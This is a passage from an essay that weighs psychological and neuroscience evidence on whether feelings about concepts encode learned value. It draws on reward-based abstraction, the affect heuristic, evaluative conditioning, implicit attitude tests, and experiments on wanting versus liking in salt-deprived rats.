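The animal could avoid this mistake by treating "water when thirsty" and "water when not thirsty" as different situations. Pooling by value would then be harmless, but the animal would group food with water before drinking and separate them afterward. Human concepts of food and water don't merge and separate like this during the day, so something other than current value must keep them apart. Bisimulation could do this because eating leaves the animal thirsty and drinking leaves it hungry. If thirst and hunger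 have different consequences, food and water remain distinct even when they are equally valuable.

### Experiments on reward and human abstraction

Reward does affect how people group things. In *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) showed 33 people cartoon characters that differed in colour, mouth direction and stripe orientation. Participants had to learn which of two fruits each character preferred. In each block of trials, only two of the features determined the answer, but participants didn't know which. They could learn all eight combinations separately or ignore the irrelevant feature and learn only four.

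The researchers fitted a reinforcement learning model of each strategy to people's choices. The four-combination model fitted better in 212 of 449 blocks (47%). Most people started with the eight-combination strategy, but by their last block most were using the four-combination one. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that responds to expected value, was higher in blocks where people ignored the irrelevant feature.

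A second experiment tested whether reward causes this kind of abstraction. Twenty-two of the participants lay in a brain scanner and earned money by making a disc on a screen grow. They did not know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature, such as a colour. They then played the fruit game again. The four-combination model fitted better in 123 of 176 blocks (70%) when the rewarded feature was relevant, compared with 90 of 176 (51%) when that feature was irrelevant.

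This is fairly good evidence that reward can influence which features people use. But the participants could already tell red from green, so they were choosing among existing concepts rather than forming new ones. The model of the simpler strategy was also given the relevant features from the start, while people had to discover them. Cortese and colleagues tried a combined model that had to discover the relevant features, but report that it explained the choices less well than the simpler models.

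Reward also can't create a useful concept where the world has no suitable pattern. In *Neurocomputational modeling of rule abstraction and memorization during probabilistic stimulus-reward learning*, Schlegelmilch, Dinu and colleagues (2025) found that people discovered rules suddenly when features combined systematically to predict reward, but gradually memorized individual items when they didn't. Reward was available in both kinds of problem, so reward alone can't explain why people formed an abstraction in only one.

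*Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus* (Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues, 2023) reports the result closest to Sotala's prediction. Twenty-seven people steered a figure through four connected rooms to find two hidden rewards. A cue indicated whether the rewards were in horizontally or vertically adjacent rooms. When the cue linked two rooms as possible goals, the activity patterns for those rooms became more alike in the hippocampus, which helps represent places, and in the orbitofrontal cortex. People with a stronger effect learned the task better. However, the pairing changed with the cue from one trial to the next, so it looks more like a temporary adjustment to a goal than a lasting concept.

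Other parts of the brain seem to keep descriptions of things separate from their current usefulness. In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) found that prefrontal regions represented identical items differently depending on how useful they were for the current goal, while sensory regions did not. In rats, even the hippocampus can keep the two separate. In *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026) recorded from rats that ran the same maze with different goals. The rats' maps of the maze stayed aligned, and activity marking the current goal varied largely independently of the maps. An animal with such a map doesn't have to relearn the maze when its goal changes.

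### Learning without reward

Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik reported in 1930 that rats can learn a maze before it contains any food. One group of rats found food at the end every day. Another group improved little during ten days without food, then found food on the eleventh. On the twelfth day, these rats made about as few errors as the first group. They had apparently learned the layout without food and used this knowledge once they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

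Reinforcement learning models can describe such learning with a state prediction error, which measures how unexpected the next situation is, regardless of how good it is. *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans* applies this idea to people. Participants saw neutral images followed by videos of sweet or salty food arriving on the left or right of a screen. The researchers took pupil dilation as a sign of the food's expected value and gaze direction as a sign of its expected location, so they could model learning about each separately. A learner that predicts what comes next can group situations by what follows them, even if none of it is rewarding.

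Sotala accepts in the blog post that people have an "automatic unsupervised learning component", which builds models of the world independently, but points out that novelty is rewarding and that people are curious about some subjects and not others, so reward still guides which concepts they form. This could explain why the rats explored the maze, but not why they learned this particular layout, which depended on the maze. And if every concept counts as forming around reward because learning is rewarding, the claim no longer predicts which situations will share a concept.

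### Aronowitz on dividing up possibilities

Sotala treats concepts as products of reward. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that the way a person divides up possibilities is partly independent of their current rewards and is itself part of what they value. Aronowitz therefore opposes theories that locate a person's values only in explicit quantities, such as rewards or action values.

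Aronowitz begins with a case that suits those theories. An engineer is building a robot to find its way out of hedge mazes, and has to choose how it will represent them. The value of a representation *c* is the expected utility U of the best plan the robot can make with it, minus the cost C of using it:

VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

A robot that only has to escape needs to represent little more than the floor plan, while one that trims the hedges needs to represent their height. Someone who saw the two representations could guess which robot had which job. But the engineer chose the rewards first and derived the representations from them, so the representations only reflect what the robots value.

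The way people divide up experience also has sources other than reward. Aronowitz cites an experiment in which people watched videos and pressed a key whenever they thought a new event began. French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when someone changed direction, which fits how the two languages use verbs of motion. Aronowitz adds that revising these divisions every time our values change would take effort and be risky, so old divisions can outlast the values that produced them.

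Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. She no longer cares about keeping meat and dairy apart, and her feelings fit her new beliefs. Yet when she plans lunch, she still asks herself whether she wants meat or dairy, which leads her to different meals than asking whether she wants something spicy would. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly values her former religious life.

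The argument shows convincingly that current rewards don't determine all of a person's concepts, but it is less convincing that the remaining divisions are values. French and German speakers divide events differently, but we can't infer from this what they care about. Masha's question could be a habit that reveals what she used to value, and Aronowitz found no study that tests whether past values survive in present divisions.

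A somewhat stronger example is Hamza, who always picks the option best for birds, but compares only single and double panes when he buys windows. He knows that the coating matters far more to birds, but doesn't think to ask about it. One lapse looks like carelessness, but if he never thought of the questions that matter to birds, we might reasonably doubt how much he cared about them, even if he felt strongly whenever the subject came up.

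If Aronowitz is even partly right, a person's values can't consist only of concept affect. Masha may feel the same about meat and dairy, but the division between them still shapes what she eats for lunch. Asking how she feels about each option would not reveal the options she never considers.

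## Feelings attached to ideas: nuclear power, health habits and conditioned attitudes

Sotala first supports the identification thesis with two American surveys from the 1990s, one of teenagers' health habits and one of support for nuclear power. In both, people who felt better about an idea were more likely to act on it or support it. Sotala infers that such feelings "seem to influence people's behavior". Such surveys can't establish this influence, but experiments that create a new feeling provide stronger evidence for it.

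### Scoring the images a word evokes

Both surveys used word association. An interviewer names a target, such as a city or a technology, and repeatedly asks for the first thought or image that comes to mind. Respondents rate each of their images from very negative (−2) to very positive (+2), and the researcher adds up or averages the ratings. *The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a respondent whose images of San Diego, including good beaches and a zoo, totalled 10 points, while their images of Denver, including a busy airport and busy streets, totalled 1. In one study, scores like these predicted where people went on holiday over the following 18 months.

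The method suits the thesis because it records people's responses to the mere idea of a thing instead of inferring their feelings from their choices. However, a rating may not reflect a feeling. Someone can rate "busy airport" at −2 as a considered opinion without feeling anything unpleasant at the time.

Benthin and colleagues (1995), in *Adolescent Health-Threatening and Health-Enhancing Behaviors*, applied the method to five harmful behaviours, including drinking beer and smoking, and three healthy ones, including exercise and wearing a seat belt. Every behaviour evoked both positive and negative associations. The harmful ones shared many attractions, such as fun, easier socializing and physical excitement. Teenagers who took part in an activity were far more likely than the others to associate it with good things, and less likely to associate it with bad ones.

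Peters and Slovic (1996), in *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions in the Perception*, compared two influences on support for nuclear power in a representative sample of American adults: the feelings attached to people's images of it, and their worldviews, or general outlooks on society, such as egalitarianism. The two were related, but each improved the prediction of support after accounting for the other. Egalitarianism was only modestly related to the perceived risk of nuclear plants, with a highest correlation of 0.27, or about 7% of the variation between people. Smith and Leiserowitz later used affective images in four national surveys about global warming between 2002 and 2010, and found that affect predicted perceived risk better than worldview did.

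Worldview helped predict support even after accounting for the image score. Either concept affect is not the whole of a person's value function and support depends partly on something else, or six quick ratings are too crude to capture all of the feeling and worldview reflects some of what they miss. Sotala's claim that affect encodes value "at least partially" is compatible with both explanations.

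### Did the feeling come first?

Teenagers may drink because they associate beer with pleasant things, or they may have formed those associations because they enjoyed drinking. Benthin and colleagues compared teenagers who drank with those who didn't, which can't separate these explanations. A belief that reactors are dangerous could produce both bad feelings about nuclear power and opposition to it. Support for a technology is also self-reported, so a respondent's mood that day could affect both answers. The holiday study avoids the problem of mood, but an earlier good trip to San Diego could have produced both the happy images and the return visit.

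Following the same people over time helps a little. Gerrard, Gibbons and colleagues (1996), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Reciprocal Nature of Risk Behaviors and Cognitions*, questioned 477 teenagers in rural Iowa about reckless driving, drinking and smoking, and questioned most of them again in each of the next two years. Those who said at the start that health and safety influenced them less went on to take more risks a year later, even after the researchers controlled for their earlier behaviour. The effects were small, with standardized coefficients of −0.17 for driving, −0.11 for drinking and −0.09 for smoking. (A coefficient of −0.17 means that a difference of one standard deviation in concern goes with a difference of 0.17 standard deviations in behaviour, in the opposite direction.)

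Teenagers' thinking also changed along with their behaviour. Those who began to drink more reported that health concerns influenced them less than before (coefficient −0.29). Gerrard and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from interviews a year apart which changed first. They also measured thoughts about risk, not feelings. But they cite a related study in which two of them asked young adults for their image of the typical smoker, drinker or reckless driver. These images became more favourable among people who increased the behaviour, and favourable images predicted more of it.

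If feelings encode learned value, we would expect feelings and behaviour to influence each other, since a learner's estimates should change with what it experiences. This is a problem only for someone who uses the correlation between them to measure how strongly feelings drive choices.

### The affect heuristic

People also consult their feelings when they judge facts. Slovic and colleagues call this the affect heuristic. On their account, people's ideas of objects and events have positive and negative feelings attached, and checking the overall impression is quicker than weighing pros and cons.

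Their main evidence is that people tend to see smoking and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines and antibiotics as the reverse. In reality, risk and benefit are more likely to rise together, because societies tend to ban things that are dangerous and useless. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit depended on how strongly people liked or disliked the activity.

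Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested this in 2000 by giving people information about only the risks or only the benefits of nuclear power. People who read that the benefits were high judged the risks to be lower, and people who read that the risks were low judged the benefits to be higher. Unfavourable information had the opposite effect. In a second experiment, time pressure, which limits analysis, made the inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit much stronger.

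Experts do this too. Slovic and colleagues asked British toxicologists for a quick good-or-bad rating of 30 chemical items, such as benzene and aspirin. The toxicologists then judged the risk from an exposure less than a hundredth of the level that would begin to concern a regulator. The risk should have been close to nil for every item, yet 95 of the 97 toxicologists tended to see more risk in the items they rated worse. The median correlation between how good they rated an item and how risky they judged it was −0.50.

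These results show that people use one overall impression to answer several questions, much as a value function reduces everything to a single number. But they draw an odd inference from it. Suppose a technology's value is its benefit minus its risk, and someone puts the benefit at 5 and the risk at 3, for a value of 2. If they learn that the benefit is really 8, they can keep the risk at 3 and raise the value to 5. If they have independent reason to trust the value of 2, they should raise the risk to 6. People instead lowered their estimate of the risk, which neither calculation supports. They seem to have let the new information improve their overall impression and then judged the risk from that impression. A person could do this whether the feeling is the stored value or only a readout of it.

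Feelings also depart from expected reward in ways that a value function shouldn't. Slovic and colleagues offered 96 students a choice between a sure $2 and a gamble with 7 chances in 36 of winning $9. For half the students, the other 29 chances won nothing, and 33.3% took the gamble. For the other half, those chances lost five cents, and 60.8% took it, even though the loss cut the average winnings from $1.75 to $1.71. Slovic and colleagues think that people have no clear feeling about $9 on its own, but see $9 against a five-cent loss as a very good deal. They originally predicted the result from a different theory, so it is weaker evidence for the affect heuristic than it might seem.

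Probability causes a similar problem. A 99% chance of a prize has 99 times the expected value of a 1% chance. Yet Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found in 2001 that when an outcome is emotionally powerful, even a change this large makes relatively little difference to how attractive a gamble is. The feeling seems to track how good or bad the outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Sotala could reply that these odds came from a written description, whereas a learned value reflects outcomes a person has experienced. That is a reasonable defence for the walker's fear of a street, but most people also know nuclear accidents and lottery jackpots only from descriptions.

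### Creating a feeling by pairing

Psychologists can give people a feeling about something they had no opinion of before. In evaluative conditioning, a researcher repeatedly shows a neutral item, such as an unfamiliar face, together with something people already like or dislike, and then measures whether they like the item more or less than before. In 2010, Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues combined 214 studies and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered medium-sized.

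An experiment gives better evidence here than a survey, because the researcher decides which items to pair with something pleasant. Sherman and colleagues (1998), in an experiment described by Slovic and colleagues, had people study Chinese characters with English meanings, half of them pleasant ("beauty") and half unpleasant ("disease"). When people later chose between pairs of characters, they preferred the one with the pleasant meaning 70% of the time. The pairing therefore affected their choices, though these were trivial, and it may have worked through what they remembered about the characters rather than what they felt.

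If conditioned liking is a learned value, it should follow the temporal-difference rule, by which value passes from an outcome to whatever came before it. An experiment by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues (1997) is a problem for this account. They flashed a smiling or frowning face for 1/250 of a second, too briefly for anyone to recognize, and then showed a Chinese character for two seconds. People liked the characters better after smiles. The smile came first, so the character predicted nothing pleasant, and a temporal-difference learner would have given it no value. A lingering good feeling from the smile could explain the first ratings, but the original preference remained when the researchers later paired each character with the opposite face.

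A learned value should also depend on how reliably an item predicts the outcome. If something pleasant follows a picture only half the time, the picture should end up with half the value. Frank Baeyens and colleagues reported in 1993 that conditioned liking did not depend on this reliability. People also come to like things that predict nothing. In mere-exposure experiments, researchers repeatedly show people faces, nonsense phrases or characters, and a 1989 review of more than 200 such experiments found that liking reliably increased. A temporal-difference learner could show something similar if it initially gave new things a slightly negative value, since each harmless encounter would raise that value towards zero. That could explain why wariness fades, but not why people end up liking what they were shown.

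Under the temporal-difference rule, a learned value should shrink each time the item appears without the pleasant thing it was paired with. Sherman and colleagues told participants that the characters actually had neutral meanings, such as "desk" and "linen", and tested them on these. The participants learned the new meanings but kept their old preferences. Hofmann and colleagues found weaker effects in studies that measured liking after a series of unpaired presentations, so conditioned liking is not permanent. Still, it seems more persistent than the rule implies. This persistence supports Sotala's claim that people go on valuing things after the original reward has gone, but it weakens the claim that the feeling is an up-to-date estimate of reward.

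### How liking spreads

Sotala argues that affect spreads between related concepts as value does in reinforcement learning. In an example from a book on therapy, someone with a fear of snakes turns down invitations to the zoo, then becomes anxious about any situation in which an invitation might come up, and then about whatever might lead to those situations. The fear spreads backward, as value would, from the snake to the events that could lead to it. But this person never goes to the zoo, so a learner that relied only on what actually happened after each invitation would have no bad outcome to pass back. The anxiety must come from imagining where the invitation could lead, which requires a model.

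In 2002, Eva Walther studied how conditioned attitudes spread in the laboratory. Participants first saw neutral faces in pairs. Walther then showed one face from a pair with a disliked face. Participants came to dislike both that face and its original partner, which had never appeared with anything unpleasant.

The walker's learning rule can't produce this result. While the two neutral faces appear together, both have a value of 0, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and neither value changes. Later, one face's value drops to, say, −5. The partner is no longer on the screen, so its stored value stays at 0. A model-based learner could revise the partner's value if it had learned that one face leads to the other, but the faces appeared together, so neither led to the other. Association alone is a simpler explanation.

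Association can't be the whole explanation, because how the two items are related also matters. Meissner, Grigutsch and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, describe experiments in which people saw a neutral person together with a likeable one. People came to like the neutral person if the researcher described the two as friends, but to dislike that person if the researcher described them as enemies.

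Automatic reactions seem less open to such reasoning. According to Trendel, Madozier and Vohs (2018), earlier research shows that repeated pairing changes these reactions, but telling people that an earlier statement was false generally doesn't. The walker's three stored numbers likewise stay the same when the walker hears that the dog has moved away.

### How well attitudes predict behaviour

Measures of people's feelings about things predict their behaviour rather poorly, although they should predict it if those feelings guide choices. Meissner and colleagues cite one review in which correlations between self-reported attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.30, and another in which they averaged 0.38, which accounts for about 14% of the variation in behaviour.

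Psychologists hoped to do better with implicit measures, which infer an attitude from the speed and accuracy of responses instead of asking for it. In the best known, the Implicit Association Test (IAT), participants sort words or pictures with two keys. In one part, flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share the other with unpleasant words. Another part reverses the pairing. Most people are faster when flowers go with pleasant words, and researchers take the difference in speed as a measure of how much they prefer flowers to insects.

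The test picks up recognizable attitudes. *Are Implicit Associations With Nuclear Energy Related to Policy Support* (2014) reports that 704 American panel members implicitly preferred wind and natural gas to nuclear energy, but preferred nuclear to coal. The test is much worse at predicting behaviour. Meissner and colleagues report average correlations with behaviour of 0.27 in one meta-analysis and 0.14 in another. Adding an implicit measure to self-report explained only 1% to 5% more of the variation in behaviour.

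These low figures don't refute the identification thesis, because the test is a flawed measure of feeling. In the easier part, people can ignore the categories and sort everything by whether it is pleasant, which makes them faster for reasons unrelated to the strength of their attitudes. One study used a mathematical model to separate this shortcut from people's actual associations, and found that the associations predicted how much chocolate they ate while watching a video, while the ordinary test score did not. A general attitude to chocolate is also an imprecise guide to what someone will do on a particular afternoon.

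A potentially more damaging explanation, suggested by Meissner and colleagues, is that most of these tests measure liking, while behaviour depends more on wanting, the motivational pull towards a thing. Relabelling the keys "I want" and "I do not want" did not change the results. A newer version of the test therefore makes participants thirsty with salty snacks. Each time they correctly press the "I want" key for a picture of a drink, they earn a little water to drink later, so pressing the key becomes a way to get something they want. In a study of heterosexual men, the ordinary test found that they liked attractive faces of both sexes, while the new test detected wanting only for attractive women.

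The results of the two tests differed more sharply for smokers. On the ordinary test, smokers and non-smokers both responded negatively to images of smoking. On the new test, non-smokers' scores were still negative but smokers' were positive. This doesn't prove that wanting makes people smoke, since smoking could also have produced the wanting, and Meissner and colleagues don't rank the first explanation above the others. But if wanting does drive smoking, a smoker's dislike of cigarettes is a poor guide to the value their brain uses in deciding whether to light one.

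## Salt-deprived rats and the difference between wanting and liking

Some smokers dislike cigarettes but still "want" them, which raises the question of whether the brain uses wanting or liking as its value function. Researchers can study the two separately in rats by changing a rat's bodily needs overnight, then measuring how strongly a cue attracts the rat and how pleasant it finds a taste. Salt works well for this because very strong salt disgusts a healthy rat but appeals to one that lacks sodium, and laboratory rats have normally never been short of sodium. Sotala cites an experiment of this kind as evidence that affect changes with an organism's condition, as a value function must.

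### A repulsive cue becomes attractive overnight

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats with metal levers that slid into the cage through the wall. One lever appeared with a sound, and then a tube squirted a 9% salt solution into the rat's mouth. The solution is about three times as salty as seawater, and rats usually won't drink it by choice. A second lever, on the opposite wall and with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution. No squirt followed the third lever. Pressing a lever had no effect on whether a squirt came.

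Over at least 50 pairings, the rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. When the salt lever appeared, they turned away and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The researchers then injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without any squirts, so the rats saw the salt lever without having tasted salt since the injections.

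The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared. Within seconds they were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it, and they pressed it over ten times as much as on any earlier day. One rat went to the slot in the wall before the lever had come out. Their response to the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more active. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the rats may have learned to nibble levers from their experience with the sugar lever, but that would not explain why the salt lever became attractive and the third lever did not.

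Later that day, the researchers again followed the lever with squirts of salt solution. The rats now mostly reacted to the salt with pleasure, but this experience did not make the lever more attractive than it already was. After five days with free access to salt, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime. A change in the body was enough to change the rats' response to the cue, both when they became salt-deprived and when they recovered.

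Sotala cites an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which Amy Tindell and colleagues (2009) used a sound as the cue for salt and recorded from neurons in the ventral pallidum, a small area deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, report that firing rose only when the rats both lacked sodium and heard the salt cue, again before they had tasted salt in that state. The rats' movements can't explain the firing, because a rat can't approach a sound.

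Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons produce when they are active, in the nucleus accumbens of 21 other rats. This region receives dopamine and helps to motivate behaviour. Lack of sodium alone raised Fos there at most about a third as much as lack of sodium combined with the salt lever. The exact figures are uncertain because the rats were spread over four conditions, but the pattern agrees with Tindell's recordings.

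### Why a stored value would have stayed negative

Suppose each squirt of salt had a reward of −10 and training had brought the lever's value to −10. A rat that used the same learning rule as the walker would begin the test with that stored value and avoid the lever. Nothing unpleasant follows the lever during the test, so with a learning rate of 0.5 its value would rise to −5 and then to −2.5. The value would approach 0 but never exceed it, so the rat could become indifferent to the lever but not attracted to it. The value could turn positive only after the rat had tasted salt in its new condition. If salt were now worth +10, one taste would raise the lever's value from −10 to 0, and a second to 5.

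The rats also had no separate value stored for their new condition, since they had never lacked sodium before. Their instant approach to the lever is therefore strong evidence against a purely model-free account of how they valued it.

Dayan and Berridge propose that the rats had learned that a salty taste followed the lever, not just how bad the taste was. Their brains could then combine this knowledge with the body's current need for salt, which would explain why only the salt lever became attractive. Experiments on "blocking" also suggest that animals predict the identity of a reward. If one cue already predicts a reward, an animal normally learns little about a second cue that appears with the first. But if the reward changes to a different one of equal value, the animal does learn about the second cue, which it would not do if it predicted only value.

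Knowing that the lever leads to salt would still not be enough for an ordinary model-based planner, because it looks up how salt tasted last time, and these rats had only unpleasant memories of such strong salt. Dayan and Berridge suggest a solution based on Pavlov's idea that a cue activates some of the same sensory areas as the thing it predicts. If the lever activates the brain's representation of saltiness, the circuits that evaluate real salt can also evaluate this representation, using the body's current state. The rat doesn't need to remember salt being pleasant or to mistake the lever for salt. In one experiment, hungry rats that had learned that the arrival of another rat meant food was coming approached and groomed the other rat rather than trying to eat it.

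Homeostatic reinforcement learning, a theory Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014, offers an explanation of why the reward from salt itself changes. In this theory, reward depends on whether something moves the body towards its ideal state or away from it. Suppose that the ideal sodium level is 100 and that a mouthful of salt adds 5. The mouthful takes a rat at 100 away from the ideal by 5, a reward of −5. It brings a rat at 80 closer by 5, a reward of +5. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt. The theory fits a finding in *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, which reports that when healthy rats tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. In rats that lacked sodium, it rose to higher peaks than for sugar. But a lever does not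 change a rat's sodium level, so the theory explains the lever's new appeal only if the lever also evokes the taste of salt.

This ability is useful in the wild. Robinson and Berridge mention Kenyan elephants that chew salty rocks in a volcanic cave and reportedly find the salt again by following the smell of the volcano's smoke. Psychologists had already proposed general rules for this kind of behaviour. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Dalbir Bindra suggested in the 1970s that a cue takes on some of the motivational features of the reward it predicts. In the 1980s, Frederick Toates added that how strongly a cue attracts an animal depends on the body's current state, as does the pleasantness of food.

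Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned these rules into a formula. They represent the body's state by a positive number, κ (kappa), which equals 1 when the state is the same as in training. The cue's pull then takes one of two forms:

pull = κr + γV(s′)

pull = (r + log κ) + γV(s′)

Multiplying by κ can make a reward stronger or weaker, but it can't turn a negative reward into a positive one. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the second form for salt. With r = −1.3 and κ = 20, for example, the first term becomes about −1.3 + 3.0 = 1.7. This describes the reversal but does not really predict it, because they choose the form that suits the case. The formula also assumes the brain knows which cues a lack of sodium should affect, and Dayan and Berridge try to explain how it knows this.

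### Where instant revaluation fails

Robinson and Berridge note that, in some earlier experiments, rats that lacked sodium for the first time did not work harder at an action that had previously brought them salt until they tasted salt again. In others, rats immediately pressed a lever more if it had its own distinctive link with salt. Robinson and Berridge conclude that a distinctive cue is crucial, because the brain can make such a cue attractive without first working out what an action will achieve. Pressing the lever in their own experiment brought no salt, so the result shows a change in what attracted the rats, not in how they weighed one action against another.

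Revaluation also weakens as a cue gets further removed from the reward. In the 1970s, Peter Holland and Robert Rescorla found that when a food loses its value, a cue that predicts the food immediately loses much of its effect, but a second cue that predicts the first one is less affected. In the walker's case, the street is one step from the dog, and the corner and front door are further away. If people work like these animals, news that the dog has gone should change the walker's feelings about the street more readily than the unease at the corner. Most human values are more than one step from anything as basic as salt, so the experiments give little reason to expect feelings about honesty or money to adjust instantly to a person's needs.

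Long training can also make a cue harder to revalue. The usual explanation is that the animal has come to rely on stored values, but Dayan and Berridge suggest another, which they call defocusing. After many trials, the animal's expectation might become less specific, changing from "watermelon" to "something juicy and pleasant". If watermelon later makes the animal ill, it still expects something pleasant, because its expectation no longer identifies watermelon. Dayan and Berridge compare defocusing to learning a concept.

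This matters for Sotala's definition because a broad concept may respond slowly when one of the things it covers changes in value. It can still be open to new information, however. Dayan and Berridge imagine someone who smells unidentified food cooking in a London street and feels hungry. If the person has read in a newspaper that the city's street food is unhygienic, the smell may be less tempting, even though they still don't know what the food is. A bare stored value for the smell would not change until the person had a bad experience with it.

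### What the rats' faces add

When a rat tastes something pleasant, it sticks out its tongue and licks its paws. When it tastes something disgusting, it gapes and shakes its head. Researchers count these movements to measure "liking" and "disliking", and measure "wanting" by whether the rat approaches or works for something. The quotation marks distinguish these technical terms from the conscious feelings the words normally describe. Babies born with most of the cortex missing also make appropriate facial expressions in response to pleasant and unpleasant tastes, so these reactions don't prove conscious enjoyment. The identification thesis is about felt pleasantness, and a rat's facial reactions are only indirect evidence of that.

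The rats' approach to the salt lever is direct evidence of a change in "wanting". Sotala says that "wanting" appears before the rats have tasted the salt again, but concludes that both "wanting" and affective value can change with an organism's state. Tindell's recordings leave some doubt about which of the two had changed when the cue sounded, because the same group had earlier linked firing in the ventral pallidum to the pleasantness of tastes.

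The 2013 experiment supports Sotala's conclusion better. Over 80% of the rats made some "liking" movements in response to the salt lever before they had tasted salt in their salt-deprived state. This may be as close as a rat experiment can come to measuring concept affect, since the rats reacted to a sign of salt when no salt was there. The reaction was weak, however, and the salt itself later produced about six times as many of these movements.

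It is also doubtful that this pleasure drew the rats to the lever. They approached as soon as the lever appeared, whereas the "liking" movements came near the end of each presentation, when the squirt would have been due. Pleasure may have begun earlier without showing in the face, but the order of events fits equally well with the brain making the cue attractive first and then preparing for the taste. The experiment therefore shows that "liking" can change along with "wanting", but not whether "liking" contributes to the rats' behaviour.

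Sotala still focuses on "liking", reasoning that "wanting" without it resembles an unwelcome compulsion, but calls this a preliminary conjecture. It is a reasonable view of which values a machine should respect, but it is not evidence about which signal the brain uses to store value.

### Evidence that "wanting" and "liking" come apart

The best evidence for the difference between wanting and liking comes from changing one and observing the other. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, reviewed earlier research and tested rats after depleting their dopamine. (This is Terry Robinson, not the Mike Robinson of the salt experiment.) They concluded that dopamine is responsible for a reward's motivational pull, not for its pleasure or for learning about it. The claim about learning remains disputed, because the activity of dopamine neurons looks so much like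 a prediction error. The claim about pleasure has held up better, and Dayan, who favours the prediction-error account, accepts that dopamine plays no part in the main facial reactions.

Raising dopamine also increases "wanting" without increasing "liking". In 2000, Cindy Wyvell and Kent Berridge injected amphetamine, which increases dopamine release, into the nucleus accumbens of rats that had learned to press a lever for sugar. The drug made the rats press the lever more when a cue for sugar appeared, but their faces showed no more "liking" when they tasted sugar.

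Pleasure depends more on opioids, a family of chemicals that includes morphine and similar substances made by the brain. *'Liking' and 'wanting' food rewards* (Berridge, 2009) describes "hedonic hotspots" in the nucleus accumbens and ventral pallidum, each about a cubic millimetre in rats, where opioids make tastes more pleasant. Stimulating a hotspot usually increases "wanting" as well, so it is easier to find "wanting" without extra "liking" than the reverse.

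Berridge and Robinson write in *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* that large, robust brain systems produce "wanting", while smaller, more fragile ones produce "liking". They argue that addiction is mainly an excessive growth of "wanting". In their theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system lastingly oversensitive, so a cue such as a syringe or a familiar bar can set off an intense urge even in someone who no longer gets much pleasure from the drug. Zhang and colleagues add that addicts may not even expect much pleasure. If so, the urge doesn't come simply from overestimating how good the drug will feel.

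Edmund Rolls, a neuroscientist who studies the brain's reward systems, links motivation and pleasure much more closely. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines emotions as states produced by receiving or missing rewards and punishments, and motivation as a state in which an animal acts to obtain a reward it anticipates. The same genes and brain systems determine what is rewarding in both cases. When an animal has learned that the sight of a food predicts its taste, the sight itself can cause pleasure. Rolls calls this pleasure an "expected value" signal and says it makes the animal want the food. This view comes very close to the identification thesis, because the feeling represents expected reward, arises before the action and motivates it.

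On this view, "wanting" and "liking" should normally change together. In *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, Rolls (2023) estimates that genes specify around 100 basic rewards and punishments, and lists the taste of salt as a reward in salt deficiency. The 2013 experiment fits this view well because, on the same day, the lever became attractive to the rats, the sight of it produced some "liking", and the salt became pleasant. Taken alone, the experiment gives little reason to separate the two signals.

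Rolls also uses habit to explain some behaviour without pleasure. He argues that a habit formed by long training, like the lever pressing of Adams's rats, needs no emotional state between the cue and the response. Some smoking may well be habitual in this way. But habit can't explain why the salt lever became attractive to rats that had only ever avoided it, or why amphetamine suddenly strengthens the effect of a familiar cue.

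Rolls's definitions make his view harder to test. If a reward is anything an animal will work for, and emotions are the states that rewards produce, then whatever motivates an animal is connected with emotion by definition. Colombetti's distinctions help to avoid this kind of circularity, and Berridge's experiments avoid it by measuring facial reactions separately from approach. But Rolls has a fair objection to the lever experiments. He argues that responses to Pavlovian cues are a poor model of emotion, because a cue can trigger them directly, without an emotional state in between. If he is right, a rat nibbling a useless lever is weak evidence about how feelings guide deliberate action, whether one cites it for "wanting" or for affect.

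Overall, the evidence suggests that "wanting" and "liking" usually rise and fall together, because both respond to the same rewards and bodily needs. But drugs can make them diverge, and behaviour then follows "wanting".

### "Liking" as an early estimate

If "wanting" guides behaviour, it is unclear what "liking" is for. Dayan (2022) argues in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* that it speeds up learning. Food ultimately matters for its nourishment, but the gut can't signal that until long after the animal has eaten. By then, the animal has done many other things and can't easily tell which of them led to the nourishment. A sweet taste provides an immediate and usually correct prediction that nourishment will follow.

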